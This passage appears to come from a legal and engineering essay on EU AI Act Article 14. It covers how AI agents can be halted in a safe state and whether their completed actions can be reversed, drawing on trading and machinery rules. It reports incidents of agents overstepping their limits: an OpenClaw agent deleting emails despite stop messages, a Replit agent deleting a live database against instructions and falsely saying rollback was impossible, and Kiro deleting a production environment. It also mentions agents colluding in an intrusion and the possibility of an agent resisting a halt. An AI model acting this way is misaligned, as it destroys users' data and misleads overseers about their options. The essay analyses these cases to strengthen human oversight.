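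A simple comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router could have revealed the fault almost at once. The SEC criticised the firm for lacking such a control and for not linking its capital limits to an automatic block on new orders. In the EU, ESMA now expects firms that split a large order into smaller ones to check the running total as well as each piece, partly to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. The same would be sensible for an agent, because a limit on each email or payment does little good if the agent can send any number of them.

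### Citigroup's erroneous basket

At Citigroup, some of the preventive controls worked. On 2 May 2022, a trader at its London broker meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares but made an input error and created one worth $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority, which fined the firm in 2024, found that its controls had blocked $255 billion of the basket. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order.

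The automatic block stopped more than half of the basket without relying on anyone's attention. The warnings were much less effective. A pop-up window listed alerts about the order, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through them all. The firm had no control set to reject the whole basket, and its real-time monitoring was slow to escalate the problem. The manual cancellation prevented the sale of over 99% of the $189 billion, largely because the algorithm was selling slowly, which is the same advantage that a rate cap gives the recruiter.

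The sale coincided with a flash crash, a sudden plunge in prices, on the Nordic stock markets. It led ESMA and national supervisors to examine firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but their practices often differed and were not always robust. Six years of detailed rules had not produced uniformly good controls, which is discouraging for the much vaguer Article 14.

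The resulting guidance separates hard blocks from soft blocks. A soft block warns the trader, who can override it. Overriding should preferably require the trader to re-enter part of the order rather than just dismiss the warning. Firms must also have hard blocks, which a trader may not override, even with someone else's consent, without a thorough prior review of the limit. Any change to the limit should involve the risk management and compliance functions. Traders also may not split an order to get under the limit.

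Hard blocks complicate the idea that the recruiter should set the agent's limits. Being able to change a limit gives the recruiter more control, but a recruiter in a hurry can raise it from 50 rejections to 5,000. A provider could let the recruiter choose a working limit each evening, below a hard maximum that only the employer's compliance staff could change. The agent should be unable to change either limit, in keeping with recital 73's call for constraints that the system cannot override.

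### How far the analogy carries

The trading rules work partly because a trading algorithm does only one kind of thing. Every order has a price, a quantity and an instrument, so a firm can write most of its limits as numbers. A general agent sends emails, edits files, makes payments and runs code, and these actions have no common unit. The message limit carries over reasonably well as a rate cap, and the throttle as a count limit. The price collar has no equivalent for actions without a market price, such as rejecting an applicant. A provider would need separate limits for each type of action, and could not write one for a type it had not foreseen.

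A firm can also withdraw an order for some time after placing it. An email usually cannot be withdrawn once sent, so a kill functionality copied straight from Article 12 would have almost nothing to cancel. A provider can make withdrawal possible by delaying the emails. If the recruitment agent held its rejections in an outbox until nine the next morning, the recruiter could cancel any or all of them with one decision. A few hours' delay hardly matters in recruitment but would make a customer service agent useless. Undoing an agent's actions after the emails have gone out is a separate problem.

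A trading firm knows which venues it is connected to, and each venue can cut it off. An agent with a web browser and an employee's passwords can reach thousands of services. Some could suspend the agent's account, but none has a trading venue's duty to monitor its activity and cancel its pending actions. An employer could imitate a venue by sending all the agent's tool calls through a single gateway, a program that records the calls, applies limits and can block any of them. The gateway would keep working if the agent's own stop function failed. However, it would be less independent than a trading venue because the employer would run it, and it could not stop an agent that found a way around it.

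The rules for brokers that let clients trade through their market connections offer a closer model. ESMA expects these brokers to apply their own pre-trade controls, separate from the client's, and to keep exclusive authority over the settings. A company that hosts other firms' agents could do something similar, but Article 14 does not require this unless the company is itself the provider of a high-risk system.

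Traceability is perhaps the easiest part to borrow. If an agent works through an employee's account, its actions can look the same as the employee's, which makes it hard to cancel only the agent's. Giving each agent its own account and marking every tool call with the agent and the person who started it would solve much of this problem. Such a record could have shortened the four days OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents.

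The two regimes also place responsibility differently. A trading firm that buys its algorithm from a vendor remains solely responsible for compliance, and ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend or terminate the trading without the vendor's consent or help. Article 14 puts the design duty on the provider and does not expressly require the stop to work without the provider's cooperation. An employer that rents a hiring agent that runs on the vendor's servers should ask before signing whether it can stop the agent without the vendor's cooperation.

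Trading firms have a further reason to install good limits because they often risk their own money, yet Knight neglected its limits. When a hiring agent goes wrong, much of the harm falls on rejected applicants, who have no say in its controls, so there is even less reason to expect adequate limits without a clear legal duty.

A provider might argue that the AI Act does not require automatic limits, since EU lawmakers listed them for trading but not in Article 14. The argument has some force, because even the general wording of MiFID II's Article 17 mentions trading thresholds and limits. But the price collars and five-second alerts appear only in the regulation beneath it. The AI Act leaves the equivalent detail to technical standards, which are still missing more because of delay than because of a decision that fast systems can do without automatic limits. Standards writers could start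 from the tested list in the trading rules, though they would have to replace most of its numbers and some of its controls.

An abrupt stop can do damage even in trading. The 2017 answer on ESMA's website advises firms with a single high-level button to combine it with gradual procedures, because withdrawing every order at once could disturb the market. After the halt, a trading firm at least knows what it holds, since its orders are withdrawn and its purchases are on record. But if the recruiter stops the hiring agent at a random moment, an applicant may have received a rejection while the database still shows the application as open.

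## Halting a multi-step agent in a safe state

Such a half-finished run is possible because an agent consists of several connected programs, and a stop button may reach only one of them. The language model only issues tool calls. Perez explains that these take effect only when another program carries them out with its own credentials, the passwords or digital keys that give it access to an account. That program is ordinary software that calls the model, carries out the model's requests and returns the results, repeating this until the task is finished.

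Alongside the main run, the program may have handed part of the task to a sub-agent, a second run of the model with its own instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, puts sub-agents in a separate queue and runs up to eight at once by default, according to its *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. Some agents also start by themselves, either on a schedule or when something happens, such as an email arriving. If the recruiter ends the current run but leaves the trigger in place, the next email starts the agent again.

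Switching off the computer may only postpone an agent's work. Anthropic's general office agent, Cowork, skips a scheduled task if the computer is asleep when the task is due, then runs it automatically once the computer wakes, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026).

The Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents of this kind as one system, so a stop button that halts the main run but leaves its sub-agents running would not satisfy Article 14(4)(e).

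### Where to apply the halt

Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent. The table combines his entries for servers, processors and power supply, and adds credentials as a separate place.

| Place | What the halt does | What it leaves running | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The model makes no further requests | The program, which may still carry out requests it has already received | The model's provider |
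| The program that runs the model | This copy of the agent takes no further steps | Requests already sent to other services, and sub-agents or scheduled tasks on other machines | The deployer or a cloud company |
| Tool permissions | The agent can no longer use a particular tool | The program, which may try again or find another route | The deployer |
| Credentials | Services refuse the agent's requests | The model and the program, along with any access through other accounts | The deployer or the outside service |
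| Computing infrastructure | The affected machines stop | Anything on other machines; a power cut may also destroy the logs | Cloud companies and data centres |

A halt in any of these places does not undo earlier emails, payments or database changes. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that the channel between agents is another place to intervene. The attacking agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Closing that channel would have disrupted the group in a way that halting a single agent could not.

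For an employer, the most useful place to stop an agent is probably a gateway for tool calls, like the one that could stand in for a trading venue. Closing it blocks every sub-agent at once, without help from the model's provider. Withdrawing the agent's credentials is a good backup in case the agent can bypass the gateway, but it also locks out the recruiter if the agent uses the recruiter's account.

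Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that provides for a halt at several sites at once. Article 14 doesn't name any site, so the provider can choose where to build the stop, provided that the whole system halts.

### A message to the model is not a stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, could not stop the OpenClaw agent from deleting her email. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* gives her account. She had asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense the earlier conversation to make room, and in doing so it lost her instruction to wait. It then archived or binned hundreds of emails.

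According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue used her phone to tell the agent to stop, twice and in different words, but it carried on. She had to run to the computer and shut down the agent's processes there. Readers later told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message.

OpenClaw's documentation from September 2026 suggests why longer messages might fail. By default, when a message arrives during a run, OpenClaw passes it to the model at the next opportunity and the run continues. A new message aborts the run only if the user has selected the "interrupt" setting. Another page of the documentation, *slash commands*, lists a separate command, `/stop`, for aborting the current run. These pages are later than the incident, so the settings may have been different in February.

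The press reports, including The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*, all rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots, but she had little reason to invent an embarrassing error that she herself called a "rookie mistake". The agent managing her inbox was not a high-risk system, but the same design in a hiring agent would meet the stop duty poorly. The model has to interpret any sentence typed into a chat, so a stop command should go to the ordinary software around the model instead. An overseer in a hurry should not have to remember which exact word triggers the stop.

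In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent general-purpose agents and found that 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others, Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, had no documented stop although they carry out tasks autonomously. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to get involved between the initial request and the end of the task.

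On some business platforms, the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. To stop one faulty hiring agent, an employer would have to interrupt its payroll and customer service agents as well, which gives the recruiter another reason to hesitate. EU trading rules avoid this problem by requiring firms to be able to cancel any subset of their orders.

These figures describe what companies had published by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so some may have stops that are not documented, and the documented stops may not work well. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. Even so, a deployer would struggle to train its overseers to use a stop that the provider has not documented.

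### What machine safety means by a safe stop

Engineers have long distinguished between stopping a machine and leaving it safe. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires a stop function that a person can start with "a single human action" and that overrides all other functions. Running to another room to shut down several processes does not meet that requirement.

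IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop, using its power to do so, and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine. Cutting the power to a small fan is usually harmless, but a heavy rotating part may need power for its brakes.

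The stop categories apply quite naturally to agents if access takes the place of electrical power. Immediately killing the program and withdrawing its credentials corresponds to category 0. In a category 1 stop, the agent would finish or cancel the action in progress before losing its access. A paused agent that keeps its credentials resembles a machine in a category 2 stop. This is convenient for a short check, but it is a poor state to leave an agent in after a malfunction, because a stray command could restart it.

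EU machinery law goes further for autonomous machines. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless warehouse vehicle, to have a supervisory function. This function lets a person receive information from the machine and remotely stop it or move it into a safe position and a safe state, so that it causes no further risk. For machinery in general, an emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and releasing the stop control must not restart the machine.

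The machinery rules help define "safe state", which Article 14(4)(e) leaves undefined, although they do not bind the provider of a hiring agent because the agent is not machinery. In machinery law, a supervisor can deliberately bring a machine into a safe state, and it stays there until somebody chooses to restart it. A court could reasonably expect the same of software.

### The danger of an abrupt halt

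Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop. The simplest is stopping an escalator, and the halt itself is more dangerous in the other three. On an escalator, the hazard is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping usually makes people safer. Even so, a sudden halt can make riders fall, so operators stop the escalator gradually when there is no emergency.

A chemical plant must be shut down in sequence because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or toxic release the operator wanted to prevent. The plant's engineers therefore decide in advance which valves close first and what condition counts as safe. An automatic system takes the plant to that condition when a measurement crosses a set limit.

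On a railway, stopping one train can endanger the next. The 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stranded train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rails to warn the driver behind. People who request a stop also need to know that someone has received their request. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm, which worked. They saw no response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track.

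AI agents, Perez's fourth kind, combine these difficulties. Several companies control an agent's parts, the order of shutdown matters, and other systems may depend on the agent. An agent might also act to prevent the halt, which none of the older machines could do.

Perez's most serious example is the Lac-Mégantic rail disaster in Quebec. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil was parked unattended on a slope, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes. The air brakes needed the engine to maintain their pressure, so the parked train was safe only while the engine ran. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people.

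Software can have the same kind of hidden dependency. An agent that ranks emergency calls, which is an Annex III use, keeps urgent cases at the front of the queue. If an overseer halts it and no one takes over, calls still come in but nobody sorts them. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Act has no such clause, but the words "in a safe state" can serve a similar purpose.

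### The recruitment agent at step 7 of 12

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists scheduling interviews among the tasks of a typical recruitment agent. Suppose the hiring agent from the earlier example also schedules interviews, which brings its overnight task to twelve steps, and the employer does not hold the rejections in an outbox. During step 7, the recruiter sees that the agent has misread a requirement and presses the stop button.

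| Step | Task | State when the recruiter presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Read the requirements; search job boards, professional networks and the employer's files | Finished |
| 5 | Score and rank the candidates | Finished, with errors |
| 6 | Email rejections | All 200 sent |
| 7 | Close the rejected applicants' files | 120 closed, one in progress, 79 still open |
| 8 | Open files for the people to interview | Not started |
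| 9 | Find free interview times | A sub-agent is waiting in the queue |
| 10–12 | Reserve the times, draft invitations, write a summary | Not started |

Cutting off access to the model might not even end step 7. If the model has already requested all 200 closures, the program can carry out the remaining 79 without it. Killing the program would end the closures but might leave one file half updated. The sub-agent's job could remain in a saved queue, and the schedule would still start a new run the following evening.

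An orderly stop could go as follows:

1. The gateway blocks every new action at once, including actions by sub-agents.
2. The database finishes the one update in progress or restores the old entry. If it has done neither after ten seconds, the program marks the file as uncertain.
3. The program removes the sub-agent's job from the queue and switches off the schedule and any other triggers.
4. It saves a log of what the agent has done in a place that the agent cannot alter.
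5. The employer's systems withdraw the agent's credentials and shut the program down.
6. A separate checking program, with permission only to read the email records and to read and flag files, compares the log with what actually happened. If the last update went through, it finds 200 rejections, 121 closed files and 79 open ones, and flags all 200 files for review.
7. The recruiter receives the list, with confirmation that nothing is still running.

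Ordinary software carries out the whole sequence, so none of it depends on the faulty agent working correctly. Closing the gateway, the first step, matters most for speed because it ends the delay counted in the formula for the number of actions before a halt. The slower steps that follow add no further emails.

The agent should complete only the smallest unit of work that it cannot safely leave half done, which here is a single file. It should leave the other 79 files open, even though those applicants have already received rejections, because the ranking is wrong and closing more files would spread the error to more records. For a bank transfer, the smallest unit would have to include both the debit and the credit.

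Sometimes there is no time for this sequence. If the agent is sending applicants' personal data to a stranger, the employer should withdraw its credentials immediately, even if that leaves a damaged record. The provider could handle both cases with one button that starts the orderly stop and cuts all access if steps 2 to 4 take longer than 30 seconds. A second button that cuts access immediately would help in the worst cases, but it would also give the recruiter another choice to make.

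### Agents with no obvious safe state

A provider might object that many agents have no safe state to reach. A saw is safe once its blade stops, but an agent that can use any website and any program on a computer has no equivalent state. Nobody can list in advance every task it might leave half-finished. For the agent that ranks emergency calls, even a halt that leaves nothing half-finished is dangerous. According to Perez, whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on where someone halted it and what was preserved at each step, and none of the laws he surveyed deals with this.

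As the objection shows, no single definition of a safe state can cover all agents, but Article 14 can be applied without one. Most providers of high-risk systems have specified a purpose for them. The provider of a hiring agent, for example, knows that the agent will work with emails, calendars and personnel files, and can decide what state each should be in after a halt. Nannini and colleagues consider it the provider's basic compliance task to make a full inventory of an agent's external actions, connected systems and affected people. That inventory would also give the provider most of the information it needs to define a safe state.

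The documentation rules support the same conclusion. As Perez notes, Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to assess the oversight measures needed under Article 14, and Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to describe them to the deployer. Neither provision expressly requires the provider to define the safe state, but a provider can hardly show that its stop procedure leads to a safe state without saying what that state is. Perez considers these rules weak, partly because they operate before deployment. He is right that a document written before sale cannot guarantee that the agent will halt safely two years later, but it does at least give the deployer something to test.

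Microsoft's internal *Responsible AI Standard*, which Perez also examines, shows what such a description might contain. It calls for developers to describe how they would return to an earlier version and turn features off, and how long each would take to reach every endpoint. For the hiring agent, the provider could add the largest unit of work that a halt may leave unfinished, what happens to queued jobs, and how the recruiter learns that the halt is complete.

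For the emergency-call agent, the safe state has to include a way to handle calls while the agent is off. Calls could go to human dispatchers in order of arrival until the agent is running again. This would be slower than a working agent but better than an unattended queue, and the deployer would need enough dispatchers on duty for this to work.

The reply is weakest for a general agent whose provider has not excluded high-risk uses, because the provider cannot foresee every tool that a customer will connect. The provider can still set a default that lets the agent make changes only through tools with a defined stopping procedure and only read from the rest. This would make the product less flexible, but a provider that cannot say how to halt an agent safely while it is using a tool has a poor case for allowing that tool in a high-risk system.

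A European standard could settle some of these details. Nannini and colleagues describe a draft, prEN 18229-1, that covers human oversight under Article 14. In early 2026 it had not yet reached public consultation, and the standards bodies aimed to finish it by the end of the year. Until a standard exists, each provider has to justify its own definition.

Any such definition must also account for the 200 rejection emails. After the orderly stop, the agent can do nothing more, so it is in a safe state in the ordinary sense of the term. But a qualified applicant who has read the email may accept another job the next morning because of it. Preventing that requires a timely correction. Whether the provider must make such a correction possible depends on how far the power to "reverse" an output extends.

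## Whether the power to reverse an output reaches completed actions

Suppose the recruiter discovers the next morning that one of the 200 rejected applicants is well qualified. Under Article 14(4)(d), the recruiter must be able to "reverse" the agent's output. This could mean withdrawing the decision, so that the employer considers the applicant again. It could also mean undoing what the agent did to carry out the decision, including reopening the applicant's file and dealing somehow with the email it sent. The email is a completed action, meaning a step that has already taken effect outside the system. The provider has far more to build if the override duty extends to completed actions.

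Gardhouse and Oueslati read the Act as assuming that people can halt or reverse an agent's actions. They object that an agent that places orders or executes transactions may do things that nobody can undo. But Article 14 refers only to reversing an output, so their objection depends on whether an output includes the action that follows from it. The European Commission's short summary of the article doesn't settle this, because it mentions overriding the system but not reversal.

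### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, the overseer needs power only over the agent's decision or recommendation. The best evidence for this reading is the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, under which outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". An output must therefore be different from the environment it influences. If an agent requests the closure of a file in a personnel database, the request is an output, while the database is part of the virtual environment and the closed file is a change in it.

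Other provisions use "output" in much the same way. Article 14(4)(c) requires that the overseer be able to interpret the output correctly, which makes sense for a score but hardly for a deleted file. Article 86, on the right to an explanation, concerns decisions a deployer takes "on the basis of the output".

Article 7 lists what the Commission must consider before adding a new use to Annex III, including how easily people can correct or reverse the "outcome" of using the system. The legislature evidently knew how to write about reversing consequences, but it used the word "output" in Article 14.

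Supporters of the narrow reading can also cite Article 14(5), which bars the deployer from taking any "action or decision" based on a remote biometric identification until two people have confirmed it. The identification is the system's output, and turning someone away at a door because of it is the deployer's action. If "output" already covered the actions and decisions that follow from it, the drafters would not have needed to mention them separately.

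This last argument is weaker than it looks. Article 14(5) treats a decision as something the deployer takes, but Article 3(1) lists it as an example of an output, so the drafters did not use these words as strict categories. Article 14(5) also describes a process in which a person comes between the system's identification of someone and the deployer's action, so it offers little evidence about a system that both identifies and acts.

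Even on the narrow reading, the recruiter must be able to withdraw a rejection in a way that binds the agent. If the agent closes the same applicant's file again the following night because the score has not changed, the recruiter has not reversed the rejection. On this reading, other laws govern the email and whatever the applicant did after reading it.

### The wide reading

The wide reading is based on the purpose of oversight. Under Article 14(2), oversight should prevent or minimise risks, and an agent creates those risks mainly through its actions. Withdrawing a decision after all its effects have occurred does little to reduce those risks. Article 14(1) also requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which is hard to reconcile with a power to reverse outputs that lapses a second after each decision.

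*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the Commission's discussion platform Futurium that does not state the Commission's own position, argues that agents act "tool call by tool call", so oversight has to work at the level of the individual action. On the wide reading, this premise means that an agent's output and its action are the same. Once a program has deleted a file, for example, withdrawing the request to delete it has no use, and the only way to reverse the request is to restore the file.

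Nannini and colleagues similarly connect the definition's words about influencing environments with an agent's ability to change things outside itself, for example by sending emails or modifying databases. This is a good reason to think the Act covers agents, but it does not show that a modified database is itself an output.

Output and action are also separate in practice. If the email server is down, the model still issues its request, but no email goes out. The distinction matters to an engineer tracing a fault, but it is of little help to an overseer who has no power over either the issued request or its effect.

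The Court of Justice has previously declined to draw a sharp line between an automated output and the decision based on it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans. The Court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, a gap between the agency's duties and the bank's would have left people unprotected. If the Court were as concerned about gaps in Article 14, it might well read "output" broadly enough to include completed actions.

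But *SCHUFA* extended the word "decision" backwards, from the bank's decision to the score that largely determined it. The wide reading would extend "output" forwards to its effects in the world, and it is difficult to say which effects should be excluded. Reopening a rejected applicant's file is easy enough to include. But if the applicant accepts a worse job because of the rejection, that is also an effect of the output, and no provider could build a function to reverse it.

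Taken literally, the wide reading of "reverse" would prevent high-risk agents from sending any message by themselves, because nobody can undo a message once the recipient has read it. It would be strange for legislators to impose such a broad ban through one verb. A court could avoid this result by relying on the words "as appropriate and proportionate", but it would then have to decide which effects the provider must be able to undo, and Article 14 does not list them.

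### The German and French texts

The Act's language versions are equally authentic, and they differ on this point. The German version (European Union, 2024) requires that the overseer be able, roughly, to disregard the output ("außer Acht"), deprive it of force ("außer Kraft") or undo it ("rückgängig"). "Rückgängig machen" is the everyday German expression for undoing something already done, and German-language software uses "rückgängig" for its undo command. The term suits the wide reading, although the object to be undone is still the output ("Ausgabe").

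The French version of the Act uses the verbs "ignorer, remplacer ou inverser" (ignore, replace or invert). Inverting an output suggests turning it into its opposite, such as changing a rejection into an invitation. A person can do that to a decision but hardly to an email that has already arrived. The French text therefore favours the narrow reading, that "reverse" covers only decisions. Ignoring a result, replacing it and inverting it are also three different actions, which answers the objection that "reverse" would add nothing to "disregard" and "override" on this reading.

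Neither version can settle the matter, because since *Bouchereau* (1977) the Court of Justice has resolved conflicts between language versions by looking at the purpose and general scheme of the rules. Small differences of wording may also be accidents of translation, so a single verb is weak evidence. In Article 14(5), for example, the German text forbids measures taken "allein" (solely) on the basis of an unconfirmed identification, while the English and French texts have no such word.

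### How software undoes completed work

A purposive reading has to take account of what engineers can undo. The simplest technique is to save a copy of the system's state (a checkpoint) and restore it later (a rollback). This works well for files, code and databases that only the agent has changed, but badly when other people have also changed them since the checkpoint. Suppose the employer copies its personnel database at ten in the evening, the agent wrongly closes 121 files overnight, and staff update 15 other records at eight the next morning. Restoring the whole copy at nine would reopen the 121 files but also erase the 15 updates. The provider would do better to save the old value of each record the agent changes, so that the recruiter can restore only those records.

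Databases have a stricter method for short operations, which groups changes into one transaction so that either all of them take effect or none do. This often involves locking the records until the transaction ends. An agent's overnight run can't reasonably be one transaction, because staff might be unable to use the records for hours. Undoing the transaction also wouldn't remove emails from applicants' inboxes, which are outside the database.

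Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) addressed such long-running jobs in *Sagas*. They proposed dividing the job into short transactions, T1, T2 and so on up to Tn, and pairing each with a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on, that cancels its effect. The database system then guarantees one of two sequences:

- T1, T2, …, Tn, if the whole job succeeds; or
- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1, if the job fails after step j and the system compensates the finished steps in reverse order.

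Compensating a step does not necessarily return the database to its earlier state. For example, if a flight has 40 bookings, a saga adds one and other customers then add five, the total is 46. If the saga then fails, the system should subtract one, leaving 45, because resetting the total to 40 would erase the other customers' bookings. This is what the total would have been without the cancelled booking, as long as that booking did not affect anyone else. If the flight briefly appeared full and a traveller bought a ticket elsewhere, the compensation does not undo that purchase.

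The guarantee also applies only when a job fails to finish, which triggers the saga's compensating steps automatically. The hiring agent may finish every step and still be wrong, so a provider that uses this technique must keep the compensating steps available after the run ends and let the recruiter start them.

Delaying an action lets a person cancel it before there is anything to undo. Gmail's "undo send" function holds a message for up to 30 seconds so that the user can cancel it before it is sent. The outbox that holds the agent's rejections until nine in the morning works the same way with a longer delay, but the extra time only helps if someone looks at the outbox.

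A provider should also generally put steps that nobody can undo after the steps most likely to expose a fault. In the earlier example, the agent emailed the rejections at step 6 of 12, and the recruiter pressed the stop button during step 7. If the provider had put the emails last, the recruiter would have stopped the agent before it sent any.

More recent work applies these ideas to language-model agents. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than to check the code beforehand. Its design therefore combines an undo function with limits on the damage from actions that cannot be undone. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adds compensating steps to a group of cooperating agents. It keeps the record of completed work outside the models' limited working memory and has separate agents check the results. This design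 would have suited the case of Summer Yue's inbox, where the OpenClaw agent lost her instruction when it condensed the conversation.

Some of these designs use a model to work out how to undo a step. This is convenient for a general agent with hundreds of tools, but the misunderstanding that caused the error could also spoil the repair. For a hiring agent with a dozen known tools, the provider can write and test the compensating steps before sale.

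The provider also has to record enough to make reversal possible. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically for purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation, but it does not list reversal among those purposes. A log might show that the agent updated a file without showing what the file contained before the update.

### Replit and Kiro

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr. Lemkin was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. By his account, the agent then told him that a rollback would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data.

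Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He said the agent was working in development but deleted data from the live production database. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development from production and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. He also said that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, and that Replit kept backups that let users restore an entire project with one click.

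Replit had therefore built a way to reverse the action, but the user nearly didn't use it because he had asked the agent, which wrongly told him that reversal was impossible. Article 14(4) requires that the overseer be "enabled" to reverse an output, and someone who believes such an answer is hardly enabled to do so. A provider should show what the overseer can restore, and until when, in an ordinary part of the interface that the model does not write.

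The December 2025 outage involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is more disputed. Gardhouse and Oueslati write that Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Financial Times, which first reported the story in February 2026, wrote that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment.

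Amazon rejected that explanation and blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls. An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption affected one service in one region, a tool that customers use to track their AWS spending. Its storage, computing and database services kept running. If so, "regional outage" overstates what happened. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

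Amazon has an obvious interest in defending a product it sells, but the accounts conflict less than the argument suggests. Excessive permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so. Either way, requiring a second person to approve the deletion would probably have prevented the outage.

Neither agent was doing an Annex III task, so Article 14 would not have applied, but the incidents still help in judging what "reversible" should mean. Amazon could rebuild the deleted environment, but it could not undo the hours customers spent without the service. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sensibly counts an action as reversible only if the organisation can reverse it within a time it can tolerate. For a hiring agent, applicants should also be able to tolerate that time.

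### A middle reading

Under a third interpretation, "output" has the narrow meaning, but the provider must also keep actions reversible where feasible and give a person the chance to intervene before any irreversible step.

The structure of Article 14(4)(d) supports this interpretation. The overseer must be able, "in any particular situation", to disregard, override or reverse the output. The overseer can disregard a tool call before the program carries it out, but can only reverse it afterwards. If the agent acts at once and the action is irreversible, the overseer has none of these powers in that situation. The provider can avoid this by making the action reversible or by delaying it. On this view, either measure is enough, so Article 14 does not require anyone to reverse an irreversible action.

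Sorting the agent's steps then becomes the main design task. An action is reversible if the recruiter can restore the earlier state in time. It is compensable if a further action can make up for most of the effect, and irreversible if nothing can. The table applies the three readings to the recruitment agent's twelve steps.

| Step | Can the employer undo it? | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Wide reading |
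|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 and 9: read, search, find free times | Mostly nothing to undo; it can delete copied data | The recruiter can ignore the results | Same as narrow | The recruiter can also have the copied data deleted |
| 5: score and rank | Reversible | The recruiter can discard or change the ranking | Same as narrow | Same as narrow |
| 6: email rejections | Irreversible; a correction compensates only in part | The recruiter can withdraw the decision | The agent holds the emails until the recruiter has had a real chance to cancel them | The agent may not send them unaided, or must at least offer a full remedy |
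| 7–8: close and open files | Reversible while the old values exist | The recruiter can withdraw the decision behind the change | The provider supplies a tested way to restore each file | Same as middle |
| 10: reserve interview times | Compensable by cancelling | The recruiter can reject the times | The provider supplies a cancellation for each reservation | The recruiter can also repair effects on other people's calendars |
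| 11–12: draft invitations, write a summary | Reversible | The recruiter can discard the drafts | Same as narrow | Same as narrow |

The readings differ most over step 6. The narrow and middle readings are the same for eight of the twelve steps, and the middle and wide readings lead to the same design for the files. A provider therefore does not need to wait for a court ruling before building most of this.

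Standard Intelligence's guide to overseeing agents proposes a similar division. An agent may carry out low-risk, reversible actions without approval. For medium-risk actions, such as updating a candidate's status or scheduling a meeting, it acts immediately but notifies the overseer, who can reverse the action within a set period. It must wait for approval before high-risk or irreversible actions. The guide has no legal authority, and scheduling is a doubtful example, since an invitation that reaches a candidate is as hard to withdraw as any other email. But the guide shows that a provider could build a system that fits the middle reading.

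Providers will be tempted to classify too many actions as reversible. Closing a file is reversible only until the employer's retention policy deletes its documents, which might happen six months later or the same night. A rejection looks reversible if one assumes that correcting it restores the applicant's position. Under Article 7, the Commission may not treat an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. This rule governs additions to Annex III and does not bind providers under Article 14, but providers seem to have no good reason to apply a looser test to their own products.

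Compensating properly for the rejections would require more than an apology. The provider could prepare the correction email in advance, link it to the reopening of the file, and have the agent keep a few interview places free for two days. An applicant who receives a correction the next morning could then still get an interview. If the agent has already filled every place, the recruiter can only apologize.

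Article 14(5) is a difficulty for the middle reading, because its express confirmation rule for biometric identification counts against any general duty to approve irreversible steps. It counts less against a duty to provide an opportunity to cancel, which doesn't require anyone to confirm anything. If the recruiter's emails are held in an outbox until nine, for example, they go out then unless the recruiter cancels them. The middle reading is therefore most convincing when a delay can satisfy it, and more doubtful when it would require a person to approve each step.

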